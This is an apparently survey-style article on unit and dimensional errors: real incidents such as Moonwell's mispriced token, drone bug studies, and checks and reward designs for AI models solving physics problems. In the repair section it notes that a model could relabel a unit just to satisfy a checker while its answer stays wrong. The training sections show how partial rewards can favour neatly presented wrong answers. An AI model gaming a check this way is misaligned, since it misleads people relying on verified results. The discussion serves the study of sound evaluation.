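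Unit checks cannot catch some errors that closely resemble unit errors. German and Swiss builders were constructing a bridge across the Rhine at Laufenburg. Both countries measure heights in metres above sea level, but Germany's reference level derives from the North Sea at Amsterdam and Switzerland's from the Mediterranean at Marseille. The two levels differ by 27 cm.

The planners knew about the 27 cm difference and included a correction, but they gave it the wrong sign, which doubled the difference to 54 cm. The builders discovered the mismatch in 2003, before finishing the bridge.

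Like other sign errors, this one passes a unit check. A stricter checker could label each height as German or Swiss, much as PhysFrame labels coordinate frames, and reject any direct comparison of the two. That would show that a correction was needed, which these planners already knew. To catch the wrong sign, the checker would need to store the offset and do the conversion itself, as some unit libraries do for Celsius and kelvins. Surveyors could also catch it without software by measuring one point in both systems and comparing the difference with the planned correction.

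### Moonwell

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending service. Borrowers deposit tokens as security for their loans. If the security's value falls too low, anyone may repay some of the loan and take tokens in exchange, a process called liquidation. Moonwell therefore needs each token's price in dollars, which it gets from price feeds, programs that report market prices.

One of the tokens, cbETH, represents a holding of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In February 2026 a cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. The right calculation multiplies the token's price in ether by the price of ether in dollars:

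1.12 ether per cbETH × 1,960 dollars per ether ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH.

An upgrade on 15 February left out the multiplication, so Moonwell valued each cbETH token at $1.12. According to Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026), automated traders seized 1,096 cbETH before Moonwell's risk manager intervened. Those tokens were worth about $2.4 million at the correct price and about $1,200 at Moonwell's price.

The usual figure for the loss is $1.78 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes this as bad debt, or loans that Moonwell could no longer expect to recover. Borrowers also lost money. MEXC reported on a later recovery plan that put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million.

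A check would have caught the mistake only if it distinguished dollars from ether. If prices are plain numbers, a check would accept either 1.12 or 2,200. If money is one dimension, with dollars and ether as units, the code passes a dimensional check but fails a unit check. If each currency is its own dimension, as in the labelling tool from Trail of Bits, the code also fails a dimensional check, because it needs dollars per cbETH and has ether per cbETH.

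Separate dimensions help only if the price feed is labelled correctly, because the feed delivers only a number. The feed's name, cbETH/ETH, is market notation for the price of one cbETH in ether, so the correct unit is ether per cbETH, the reverse of what the slash suggests. A model that inferred the label from how Moonwell's code used the feed would probably have written "dollars per cbETH", and the check would have passed.

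The check would also have needed to cover the price feeds. Rekt describes the cause as one wrong setting in an otherwise routine upgrade to those feeds. Someone who checked only the formulas for loans and liquidations might have found them all correct.

A simpler test, which needs no labels, is to compare the old and new prices before switching. This would have exposed the mistake, because the upgrade immediately cut the price of cbETH by a factor of about 2,000. Moonwell had good reason to make such comparisons, because another mispriced token had left it with almost $3.7 million of bad debt in November 2025.

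The role of AI in the loss is disputed. The code change record lists Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, as a co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, treats the loss as harm from an AI system. Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that a security auditor also blamed the AI at first, but that others contested this.

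The co-author line shows that the model took part, but not that it chose the wrong feed or wrote the faulty setting. The same check would have caught the mistake whoever made it. People also had to approve the change before it took effect, and Moonwell's earlier loss suggests that its price checks were already weak. It seems fair to count this as an error in code that a model helped write, but it isn't good evidence that models make such errors more often than people, because nobody has counted the similar upgrades that either group got right.

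### Bug and crash rates for drones

A handful of cases can't show how common unit errors are. Drone software may give a better estimate, because the ArduPilot and PX4 autopilot projects keep public lists of their bugs. When Taylor and colleagues introduced SA4U, which infers units partly from simulated flights, they wrote that unit errors account for over 10% of bugs in drone software and that over 30% of unit errors cause crashes, but both claims need qualification.

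The 10% comes from *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in which Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) sorted 277 bugs in the two autopilots by cause. They classed 183 as semantic bugs, meaning that the code specified the wrong behavior for the drone rather than misusing memory or a sensor. Incorrect unit conversions contributed to over 10% of the semantic bugs. That is 6.5% of all 277 bugs, or about 18.

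Even the 6.5% includes errors of orientation as well as errors of unit. In one example from the study, ArduPilot received an altitude above sea level in a message and stored it as an altitude above the launch point. A drone that takes off from a field 200 metres above sea level and is sent to 250 metres above sea level should climb 50 metres, but with this bug it would climb 250. This is the same kind of confusion as at Laufenburg, and an ordinary unit check would miss it because both altitudes are in metres.

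That bug may be typical. Taylor and colleagues tested SA4U on six unit bugs from the earlier study, chosen because they could still build the old software, and all six involved a frame of reference. Some may also have involved a wrong unit, but an ordinary unit check would probably catch well under 6.5% of drone bugs.

The 30% crash rate is harder to trace because the 2021 study doesn't give a separate crash rate for unit errors. Among all semantic bugs, 18 of 183 (10%) caused crashes. In the same study, about 34% of sensor bugs had serious symptoms, but those are a different group. The figure for unit errors may come from the study's underlying data, since Taylor and one other author worked on both papers. Even so, 30% of 18 unit errors is only five or six crashes, and six would be compatible with a true rate between about 16% and 56%.

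Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) examined the same two autopilots in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* and found no separate class of unit errors. They collected 569 bugs, judged 168 to be specific to drones, and divided those into eight causes, such as wrong limits, wrong mathematics and faulty hardware support. A missing conversion could fall under mathematics or several of the other causes, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 6.5%. The results also show how much such a figure depends on the categories researchers choose.

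### Errors that leave no record

Accident records give a distorted picture of the errors people make, because most errors never cause an accident. A wrong dimension often produces an absurd result, which the programmer notices and fixes quickly, but a value that is off by a factor of 2.2 or 4.45 can still look believable. Suppose programmers make 500 dimensional errors and 500 scale errors, and testing removes 99% of the dimensional errors and 90% of the scale errors. That leaves 5 dimensional errors and 50 scale errors. Anyone who looked only at accidents would conclude that scale errors are ten times as common.

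The drone studies have a milder form of this problem. Taylor, Boubin and colleagues started from more than 22,000 reports and kept only those that developers had labelled as bugs, closed between 2016 and 2020, and fixed with an accepted change to the code. This leaves out mistakes that programmers caught before release and mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

Testing probably also affects where errors survive. Most of the 14 new errors that SA4U found involved several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that even simple tests tend to expose an error inside a single function, and that programmers often misunderstand what another function expects. In one case, the developers hadn't noticed a change in the message specification. This pattern fits the accidents, in which the wrong number came from a file, a fuel slip, a patient's record or a price feed. It doesn't show that programmers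 rarely make unit errors within a single formula.

Famous cases are on the list partly because of how investigators assign blame. NASA's rules defined the root cause of an accident as the first action in the chain that proper procedure could have controlled. For the Mars Climate Orbiter this was the wrong unit, and the board listed eight other problems as contributing causes. One was that the team hadn't prepared for a final course correction, which could have raised the spacecraft to a safer altitude despite the error. Lockwood instead attributed the Flight 143 accident to many causes, including mistakes by crew and ground staff, poor management at the airline and faulty equipment. He called the idea that a "metric mix-up" caused it "simplistic and inaccurate". Under NASA's definition, the root cause might have been a mistake made before the unit error, such as the decision to take off with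 blank fuel gauges.

AI models may still need dimensional checks, because these accidents show only which errors survived review by experienced people, and a model's code may get much less review than a spacecraft's. The researcher who simulated graphene growth with GPT and Claude recorded mistakes during the work, and two of the seven in the earlier table had the wrong dimension. Hospitals' near-miss reports are similarly useful because they include errors that someone caught in time.

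## Unit checks while a model works on a problem

Software can check units while a model is working, without further training. The check can reject an answer, send the model an error message or narrow a search for a formula. Ordinary code can also do the unit conversions, so that the model has fewer chances to get them wrong.

### Rejecting answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 600 right. A check that never rejects a right answer and catches 10% of the wrong ones rejects 40 of the 400, so 600 of the remaining 960 answers (62.5%) are right. If the check catches 35%, it rejects 140, and 600 of the remaining 860 (about 70%) are right.

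In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, r the check's recall and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The table shows the result for p = 60%.

| Recall | Accepted answers that are right, no false alarms | The same, with false alarms on 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 59.0% |
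| 10% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| 35% | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 93.4% |

The top row may be realistic for graduate physics, since unit and dimensional errors were 0.8% of the labels in CMPhysBench. To reach 35% on textbook problems, a unit check would have to catch every SciBench answer that GPT-5.2 got wrong by a factor of over 100, and many of those probably weren't unit errors.

If the check wrongly flags 5% of right answers, it discards 30 of the 600. With a recall of 10%, it also discards 40 wrong answers. With a recall of 1%, it discards only 4 wrong answers, and the accepted answers are less accurate than the full set was before the check. A check improves accuracy only if it flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

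False alarms matter more as models improve. If a model gets 960 of 1,000 problems right, a check that rejects 10% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones will discard 4 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 96% to 96.2%.

Passing a unit check is weak evidence that an answer is right when the check can't detect most errors. If it catches only 10% of wrong answers, the other 90% pass, so a pass does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Failing is much stronger evidence of an error, and proves there is one if the check never raises false alarms.

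### Trying again

A model can make another attempt after a rejection, but this helps less than one might expect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the benefit. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. With up to N attempts, the probability of ending with a right answer is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

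In the example with 10% recall and no false alarms, a is 0.6 and s is 0.96. One attempt gives 60%, two give 62.4%, and no number of attempts can exceed a/s, or 62.5%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same kind of limit for model-written programs that have to pass software tests. They concluded that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one by retrying, however much computing power it uses.

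The 62.5% also assumes that all problems are equally hard. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems. In the extreme case, a model always solves 600 problems and never solves the other 400. Each retry then replaces a rejected wrong answer with another wrong answer, until one passes the check. The final accuracy is 60%, the same as with no check, so it would be better to leave the 40 rejected problems unanswered.

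### VerityMath

An early attempt to build unit checks into models' own solutions lowered their scores. In *VerityMath*, Toh, Puduppully and Chen (2023) had small models solve school word problems by writing Python programs. Each program stored the units of every quantity as a list of exponents. After each calculation, an assertion compared the units of the two sides and stopped the program if they differed.

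One problem involves two shirts at 30 dollars each with a 40% discount. A model without unit checks subtracted the discount on one shirt from the price of both, which gives 60 − 12 = 48 dollars instead of 36. The price of both shirts is in dollars and the discount is in dollars per shirt, so an assertion that the units match would have stopped the program.

The models needed further training to write programs in this form. GPT-4 models wrote the training examples. Toh and colleagues compared the resulting models with the same models trained on ordinary programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

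| Model | All problems, ordinary programs | All problems, unit checks | Problems with several units, ordinary programs | Problems with several units, unit checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 55.4 | 46.2 | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| Code Llama | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |
| Mistral | 70.4 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 |

All three models lost the most accuracy on problems with several units, the kind the checks were supposed to help with. One reason is that a program that stopped counted as a wrong answer, and the model got no second attempt. The checks could therefore lower a model's score by stopping a correct program, but had no way to raise it.

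Mistral often wrote the units or assertions incorrectly. These mistakes stopped programs that would have given the right answer on 2.3% of problems with one unit and 8.0% of those with several. Together, these were about 62 of the 1,319 test problems, so ignoring the assertions would have raised Mistral's score from 68.2% to about 73%. Ordinary programs scored 70.4%, so writing down the units may have helped when the assertions were ignored, but the gap between 70.4% and 73% is small enough to be chance.

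The models also had less training data for the unit-checked programs. GPT-4 produced usable unit-checked programs for only 4,480 of the 7,473 training problems, while the set of ordinary programs covered 6,877. Toh and colleagues think more examples could reverse the result. Current models are much better at writing programs, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But even a stronger model would gain nothing from a correctly detected unit error unless it could try the problem again.

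### Error messages and repair

An error message can help with that second attempt by showing the model where the units disagree. In the shirt problem, the message would say that the program subtracts dollars per shirt from dollars. The model can fix this by multiplying the discount by the number of shirts. But it can also relabel the discount as dollars, which satisfies the check and leaves the answer at 48.

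A unit checker's error message doesn't identify the cause of the error, and different causes need different help. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) describes a system that first classifies the error in a physics solution. If the model misunderstood the problem, the system prompts it to reread the question. If the model applied the wrong concept, the system looks up the right formula in a physics collection, and if it miscalculated, the system runs code to get the correct number. A result in metre-seconds instead of metres per second could come from any of these errors, so a unit checker would need a similar diagnostic step.

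*PhysScope* (2026) describes a system that records and checks a model's intermediate results, and gives examples of a successful and a failed repair. In the first, the model had correctly established that a gas's internal energy didn't change, but its answer gave a formula for a nonzero change. The system reported the mismatch, and the model corrected its answer on the next call. In the second, the model correctly found that two phases of a motion lasted 0.5 and 5.0 seconds but gave the total as 5.75 seconds. The system rejected that total and the model's next update, and the problem remained unsolved.

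A unit check would have missed both errors, because the wrong formula still gave an energy and the wrong total was still in seconds. In the repair that succeeded, the model also had the right result in its notes already, which a unit error message often doesn't provide.

### Restricting a search for formulas

Unit checks have a better record in symbolic regression, where a program searches for a formula that fits measurements. The program may try hundreds of thousands of formulas, and fitting the constants in each one takes time. By checking units first, it can discard many of them before fitting.

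*AI Feynman* (2019) describes an early system that first combines the variables into pi groups, which often leaves fewer variables to search over. In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023), a neural network writes each formula one symbol at a time, and the program gives zero probability to any symbol that would break the unit rules. One argument for the second approach is that pi groups remove information. Once masses and lengths have become the ratios m₂/m₁ and x₂/x₁, a formula can add one ratio to the other without breaking any unit rule.

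The program can also rule out a formula before it is complete. The conditions on the exponents in an unfinished formula are linear equations. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) solves them together and drops any partial formula for which they have no solution. Some searches penalise inconsistent formulas instead of forbidding them, according to *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026). *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) includes such a penalty in a language model's training reward.

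*Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (Bruneton, 2025) gives the clearest measurement of the benefit. Its program evolves formulas by recombining and changing the best ones, swapping only parts that have the same dimension. On 117 physics equations, it recovered 74.2% exactly without dimensional analysis and 85.1% with it. Dimensions alone determine 26 of these equations up to a constant, but the program solved all 26 either way, so the gain came entirely from the other 91, where it was about 14 percentage points.

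*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* reports a larger effect in a system where a language model proposes the formulas. Rules eliminate 71.3% of candidates before fitting. Removing them lowered exact recovery from 83.7% to 66.2% and made the search take 4.2 times as long. However, the rules cover symmetries as well as units, so the experiment doesn't show how much the unit rules contributed. The system also makes its variables dimensionless first, so the unit rules should have little to reject.

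Unit rules exclude much less if the fitted constants can have units. *AI Descartes* (2021) points out that dimensional analysis then conveys essentially no information, for the same reason that Bridgman could make the tide formula pass. But a search that requires constants to be plain numbers can't find Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², unless someone has listed G among the variables. *A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery* (2025) offers both settings and describes the strict one as smaller and faster to search and the other as more flexible. A sensible order would be to try the strict setting first and allow constants with units only if nothing fits.

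### InsightSR

All these searches need to know the units of the variables, and real datasets often leave some out. Ling, Cun and Chen (2026), in *InsightSR*, have a language model fill in the gaps. Their system repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. It reads the units given with the dataset. The model, Qwen-3.5 27B, infers any missing ones from the description of the problem.
2. The model proposes outlines of formulas, which the system checks for consistent dimensions. It also suggests useful combinations of the variables, such as powers and sines.
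3. PySR, an evolutionary search program, starts from these suggestions and fits formulas to the data. The system discards formulas that break the unit rules.
4. The model reviews the best formulas and uses the results to guide the next round.

InsightSR recovered 95% of 100 physics equations exactly. On a harder set of rearranged physics equations, it reached 80.18% accuracy, compared with 50.45% for the best earlier method. Ling and colleagues didn't test the system without the unit constraint, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from it. The model's suggestions and the repeated feedback could account for most of the improvement.

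The 95% is also weak evidence of how well the model infers units, because the physics equations come from a collection with published units. If a dataset on pendulums had a column headed "g" and the model took it to mean mass in grams, the search would discard the correct formula, 2π√(L/g), every time it came up. When a check is applied to finished answers, a wrong label may cause one right answer to be rejected, but in a search it can make the right answer impossible to find. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that accurate unit inference is critical when the description is ambiguous.

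The other tests include two artificial oscillators whose true equations aren't dimensionally consistent as written. One equation includes the sine of a position x and adds x³ to v³, where v is a speed. InsightSR's formula for this oscillator also adds v³ to xv. InsightSR must therefore have treated the variables as dimensionless or let the constants have units, and either way the unit constraint can have ruled out few formulas.

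### Conversions in a dark matter repository

Models can also make mistakes when they convert a number that they have read correctly. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude models to update AxionLimits, a collection of experimental limits on how strongly hypothetical dark matter particles could interact with ordinary matter. This strength is called the coupling, g. Papers may plot g, its square or a related quantity, such as a decay rate, so the curves need converting before anyone can compare them.

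In an early version, both the model and the program's code could convert the values. For a paper that plotted g², both could take the square root, or neither could. If g is 10⁻⁸, the plot shows 10⁻¹⁶. The recorded coupling is then eight orders of magnitude too small if neither takes the root, and 10⁻⁴, or four orders too large, if both do. Yuan and Ramanathan report errors of about eight orders of magnitude in curves that the model had otherwise read correctly.

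A dimensional check wouldn't have caught the mistake in that paper, because the coupling and its square are both pure numbers. It could catch the same mistake for a coupling measured in inverse energy, because the square has a different unit.

Yuan and Ramanathan solved the problem by requiring the model to return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity. Ordinary code then converts the values once, using a registry of conversions that they had checked against the repository's code and the physics literature. After this change, the curve from the paper that plotted g² differed from the reference by only about 10%.

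The model sometimes converted the values anyway and still labelled them as squared. The code therefore also checks whether the numbers are plausible for the named quantity. Squares of such small couplings are far smaller than the couplings, so the code doesn't take the root if the values are too large to be squares. Three papers triggered this test. Two of the resulting curves were within a factor of 1.6 of the reference, and the third was still about 2,500 times off because of a separate reading error. If the registry has no entry for a quantity, the system asks a person to review the paper, as it did for 20 of 329 papers in one run.

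The registry has to be right, because a wrong factor would affect every paper that uses it. The benchmark converts the model's curve and the reference curve to the same quantity. If it multiplies both by the same wrong factor, their ratio stays the same, so the benchmark can't detect the error.

In a newer version, a more independent agent running Claude Fable 5 chose how to read each paper and did its own conversions. It produced a sufficiently complete and accurate curve for 52.6% of papers, compared with 20.9% for the fixed procedure with the same model. In one case, the agent used a paper's own equation to convert a decay rate into a coupling, while the fixed procedure noted the equation but left the values unconverted.

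This shows that fixed conversions can be too limited when papers vary as much as these do. It doesn't show that the agent's conversions were more reliable than the registry's, because the agent also read figures better. The agent's instructions listed the quantity and units required for each type of coupling, so it didn't have to guess them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did badly with the same freedom. On papers that both models could be scored on, it succeeded with 8.6%, compared with 54.1% for Fable 5.

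### Grading answers with units

When a reference answer exists, a grader can compare both the number and the unit, which was enough to catch every planted error in BioDimBench. The open-source grader in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.physics_verifier* runs the model's program and splits the printed answer into a number and a unit. If the unit differs from the reference, it tries to convert the answer. It then compares the numbers, normally with a tolerance of 1%, and finally the units.

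For a reference answer of 36.3 m, the grader should accept "3630 cm" because it is the same length. It rejects "3630 m" with a message that the values don't match, and "36.3 kg" with a message that the units don't match. The tolerance can rise to 10% when the reference has few digits, so the grader also accepts 5.4 m for a reference of "5 m".

Most of the difficulty is in reading the answer. The code treats whatever follows the last space as the unit, with an exception for units in mathematical markup. This causes several false alarms:

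| Printed answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 9.8 m / s | The code takes "s" as the unit and can't read "9.8 m /" as a number |
| 9.8m/s | There is no space, so the code finds no unit and can't read the number |
| 25 °C | The code can't interpret the degree sign |
| 50 s⁻¹ | The code doesn't recognise a raised minus sign |

The grader rejects "25 °C" even if the reference answer is also "25 °C", because it can't interpret °C and counts any unit it can't interpret as a mismatch. In reference answers written in LaTeX, the markup scientists use for formulas, it can read 3 × 10⁸ but not 3 × 10⁻⁸, because its search pattern allows only digits in the exponent.

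Atta-Duncan's first grading program had a similar problem with scientific notation. A tester can find many such failures by grading each reference answer against itself, since any rejection must be a grading error. Having the model give the number and unit in separate fields also helps, because the code then doesn't have to find where the number ends and the unit begins.

Some graders give a separate mark for how well an answer explains its units. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow scientific instructions, such as stating units and showing a short unit check. Fixed rules handle the cases they can decide reliably. Two language models judge the rest, and both must agree before an answer passes. An answer with the right number can still fail if it doesn't show the unit check. GPT-5.1 had the highest pass rate for units, at 45.8%, and GPT-4o had 0%. These figures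 measure whether models wrote down the required evidence, so they aren't rates of unit errors.

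## Training models against dimensional checks

The checks in the previous section leave the model unchanged, but developers can also use training to improve how it handles units. They can train it on examples or build a dimensional check into the reward for reinforcement learning. The second option is riskier because it rewards any answer that passes the check, even if the answer is wrong.

### Learning units from examples

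Supervised training adjusts a model to produce answers like those in worked examples. Huang, He and colleagues used it to teach a model about units in *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (2023). They compiled a database of units and wrote DimEval, a benchmark whose seven tasks, in three categories, include predicting a quantity's dimension, deciding whether two units are comparable, and converting between units. Their trained model, DimPerc, solved 50.67% of a set of quantitative problems, compared with 43.55% for GPT-4. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and because the scores come from two different models, they don't show how much the training on units contributed.

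Training on examples doesn't always help. VerityMath's models lost accuracy after learning to write unit checks into their programs.

In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unit information more directly. They trained a small language model on about 160,000 artificial equations to find the formula behind a table of numbers. One version of the training data gave the name and dimension of each variable, and another left them out. The model found 43.75% of the test formulas with this information and 42.97% without it. Those percentages match 112 and 110 out of 256, so the difference is apparently two equations and could easily be chance.

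The information may have helped so little because of how the researchers built the equations. A program generated each equation at random, then randomly assigned physical quantities to its variables until the dimensions were consistent. Only the exponents are therefore informative, and knowing that one variable is a mass and another a force doesn't suggest Newton's second law.

### Bonuses and gates

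A reward can include a dimensional check as a bonus or as a gate. A bonus adds points for a dimensionally consistent answer, even if the answer is wrong. A gate gives an inconsistent answer zero reward and scores a consistent one only on the reward's other terms.

Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let d be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. A bonus of size b for passing makes the reward c + bd, and a gate makes it cd. If every right answer passes the check, cd always equals c, so a gate is redundant when the reward is exact correctness. If the check fails some right answers, the gate does harm because those answers get no reward.

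A gate can help when the rest of the reward is only a partial test, such as how well a formula fits some measurements. Suppose a model has to find the formula for a pendulum's period from measurements made on Earth. The table shows the rewards for four attempts, with a bonus of 0.2. Fit is 1 for a perfect match to the measurements and 0 for a very poor one.

| Formula | Exact correctness | Correctness plus bonus | Correctness with gate | Fit | Fit with gate |
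|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g) | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √(L/g) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2π√(g/L) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.007√L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last formula matches every measurement but would be wrong on the Moon. A reward for fit alone scores it the same as the correct formula, but the gate rejects it as long as the check treats 2.007 as a plain number.

A small bonus for passing a dimensional check can affect training as much as the full reward for a right answer, because common training methods compare a model's attempts with one another. The model tries a problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes three wrong attempts, and one earns 0.2 for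 passing the check while the others earn nothing. Its advantage is 1.41, the same as a right answer would get if it were the only success among three attempts, and the advantage would still be 1.41 if the bonus were 0.01.

There is still a good argument for partial credit. On a hard problem, every attempt may be wrong, and a reward for exact correctness alone then scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. A pendulum formula that lacks only the 2π is arguably a better starting point than one that swaps length and gravitational acceleration. The argument holds if the extra points go to attempts with better physics.

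### Physics-R1

In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared a reward for exact correctness with a bonus design. Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,268 physics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The "binary" reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference (within 1% for numbers) and 0 otherwise. The "dense" reward had five parts.

| Part | Points | Condition |
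|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | The final answer matches the reference |
| Format | 0.10 | The solution puts a final answer in a box |
| Dimensional | 0.15 | The solution contains at least one unit, and the software recognises every unit it finds |
| Symbolic | 0.20 | The software can parse at least one fraction in the working |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer misses a known energy or momentum balance by more than 5% |

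The "dimensional" part looks for numbers followed by units and checks the units against a list of 32. This isn't a dimensional check, because it never compares the two sides of an equation. A solution that gave a speed as "20 kg" would presumably still earn the 0.15.

The total can't exceed 1, so a right answer normally gets 1 with or without the extras. A wrong answer can never outscore a right one, because it gets at most 0.45, while a right answer gets at least 0.85 even with the conservation penalty. The extras mostly affect how wrong answers rank against each other.

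Yang illustrates the problem with eight attempts at a question whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct and earn 1 under both rewards. The table shows the four wrong ones.

| Final answer | Working | Binary reward | Dense reward | Binary advantage | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | units and fractions | 0 | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | fractions only | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.83 |
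| 19.8 | units only | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.96 |
| none | rambling | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.59 |

The dense advantages in the table follow from the listed rewards. The ones that Yang prints are slightly different and don't.

The answer of 19.8 is only 1% too large, but the dense reward discourages it more than either answer of 42.0. If the model had made only these four wrong attempts, the first would have had an advantage of +1.23 and the answer of 19.8 an advantage of zero. Training would then have made a neatly presented wrong answer more likely. Yang filtered out problems that the model always or never solved, which should make groups with only wrong answers rarer.

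During training, the dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of pairs of attempts at the same problem, and in 87% of those pairs, both answers were wrong. Yang also argues that ranking wrong answers dilutes the reward for right ones, because it adds to the standard deviation. But by Yang's own formula, if half the attempts are right, their advantage falls by only about 3%.

The table gives the percentage of questions solved in four open-ended sets after 60 training steps with each reward. A language model graded the answers.

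| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The binary reward did better on three tests and about equally well on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the dense reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points. But the comparison used a single random seed, and results can vary a lot between seeds. Across three runs with the binary reward, PhysReason scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the 8.9-point gap there is weak evidence on its own. Scores on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A varied by less than 2 points across the same runs, so the gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points on those tests are more convincing.

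Yang didn't test the five parts separately, so the loss may have come from the points for fractions or for a boxed answer. The experiment can't show whether a real dimensional check would make a good bonus. Yang also read 30 solutions to problems that the model solved only after binary training. One of the untrained model's recurring faults was taking a shortcut that had the right dimensions but gave the wrong answer. A dimensional bonus would have rewarded those shortcuts, which hints that it might not work well.

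### SymbolicLM's gate

After the supervised stage, Yao and colleagues trained their formula-finding model with a gated reward,

R = P × D × (w₁S + w₂E + w₃N),

where the w's are fixed weights and the other terms are:

- P is 1 if software can parse the formula, and 0 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the formula is dimensionally consistent and its result has the required dimension, and 0 otherwise.
- S, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the formula's structure resembles that of the reference formula.
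- E is 1 if the formula matches the reference apart from the values of its constants, and 0 otherwise.
- N measures the fit to the data. It is R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, or 0 if R² is negative.

The gate D makes no difference to a formula that earns E, because a formula with the same structure as a consistent reference should also be consistent. The gate matters for S and N, which give partial credit, because it ensures that an inconsistent formula earns nothing even if it fits well.

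Two features of the data make a gate safer here than elsewhere. The dataset supplies the dimensions of the variables, so the model can't choose them. The reference formulas also had to pass the same dimensional rules to get into the dataset, so the gate shouldn't reject a correct answer. But Yao and colleagues don't state what dimension the check assigns to a constant in a proposed formula. If a constant could have any dimension, the gate would reject very few formulas.

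Accuracy rose from 43.75% after supervised training to 46.48% after reinforcement learning, equivalent to seven more equations out of 256. PySR, the evolutionary search program that InsightSR also uses, scored 50.59% on the same benchmark. The trained model reached 55.08% once it could revise its formulas using feedback on how well they fitted.

None of this isolates the effect of the gate, because Yao and colleagues didn't train a version without it. Their accuracy measure is also poorly suited to detecting that effect. It counts a formula as correct if its predictions are within a set tolerance at every test point, and a dimensionally inconsistent formula such as 2.007√L could pass. A better test would compare models trained with and without the gate on data outside the training range, such as pendulums on the Moon.

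### A penalty that starts late

*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* describes a system, PiT-PO, that takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains a language model during the search for a single formula, and it penalises inconsistent units only after a formula already fits fairly well. The reward is

R = −log(error) − 0.005 × size − penalties,

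where the error is the mean squared error and the size is the number of symbols and operations in the formula. The penalty is 1 for inconsistent units and 0.5 for a formula that isn't smooth. Users can add further penalties for a particular field. All of them apply only when the error is below a thousandth of its initial value. The stated reason for the delay is that strict rules early in the search could make the model discard promising formulas.

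This penalty is mild. If the logarithm is natural, an inconsistent formula can offset it with an error 2.7 times smaller. Errors in these searches differ by many powers of ten, so an inconsistent formula that fits much better will still score higher, whereas under SymbolicLM's gate it would receive no reward.

PiT-PO, using Llama-3.1-8B, recovered the correct form of 34.2% of 111 rearranged physics equations. An earlier system that used the same model without training it recovered 30.6%. Removing PiT-PO's physical penalties made its errors substantially larger, especially on data outside the training range. But the experiment removed all the penalties together, so it doesn't show how much the unit penalty contributed.

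The unit penalty can't have contributed much to two of PiT-PO's best-known successes. The first is the exact equation of an artificial oscillator, which no other system tested found. That equation, like the oscillator equations in InsightSR's tests, isn't dimensionally consistent as written, so a strict check would have penalised the right answer. The second is a formula for turbulent flow over hills, and its two input variables are already dimensionless.

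### Tests based on physical laws

Partial credit can work better when it depends on the physics of the particular problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, trained models with the reward

R = 0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2A,

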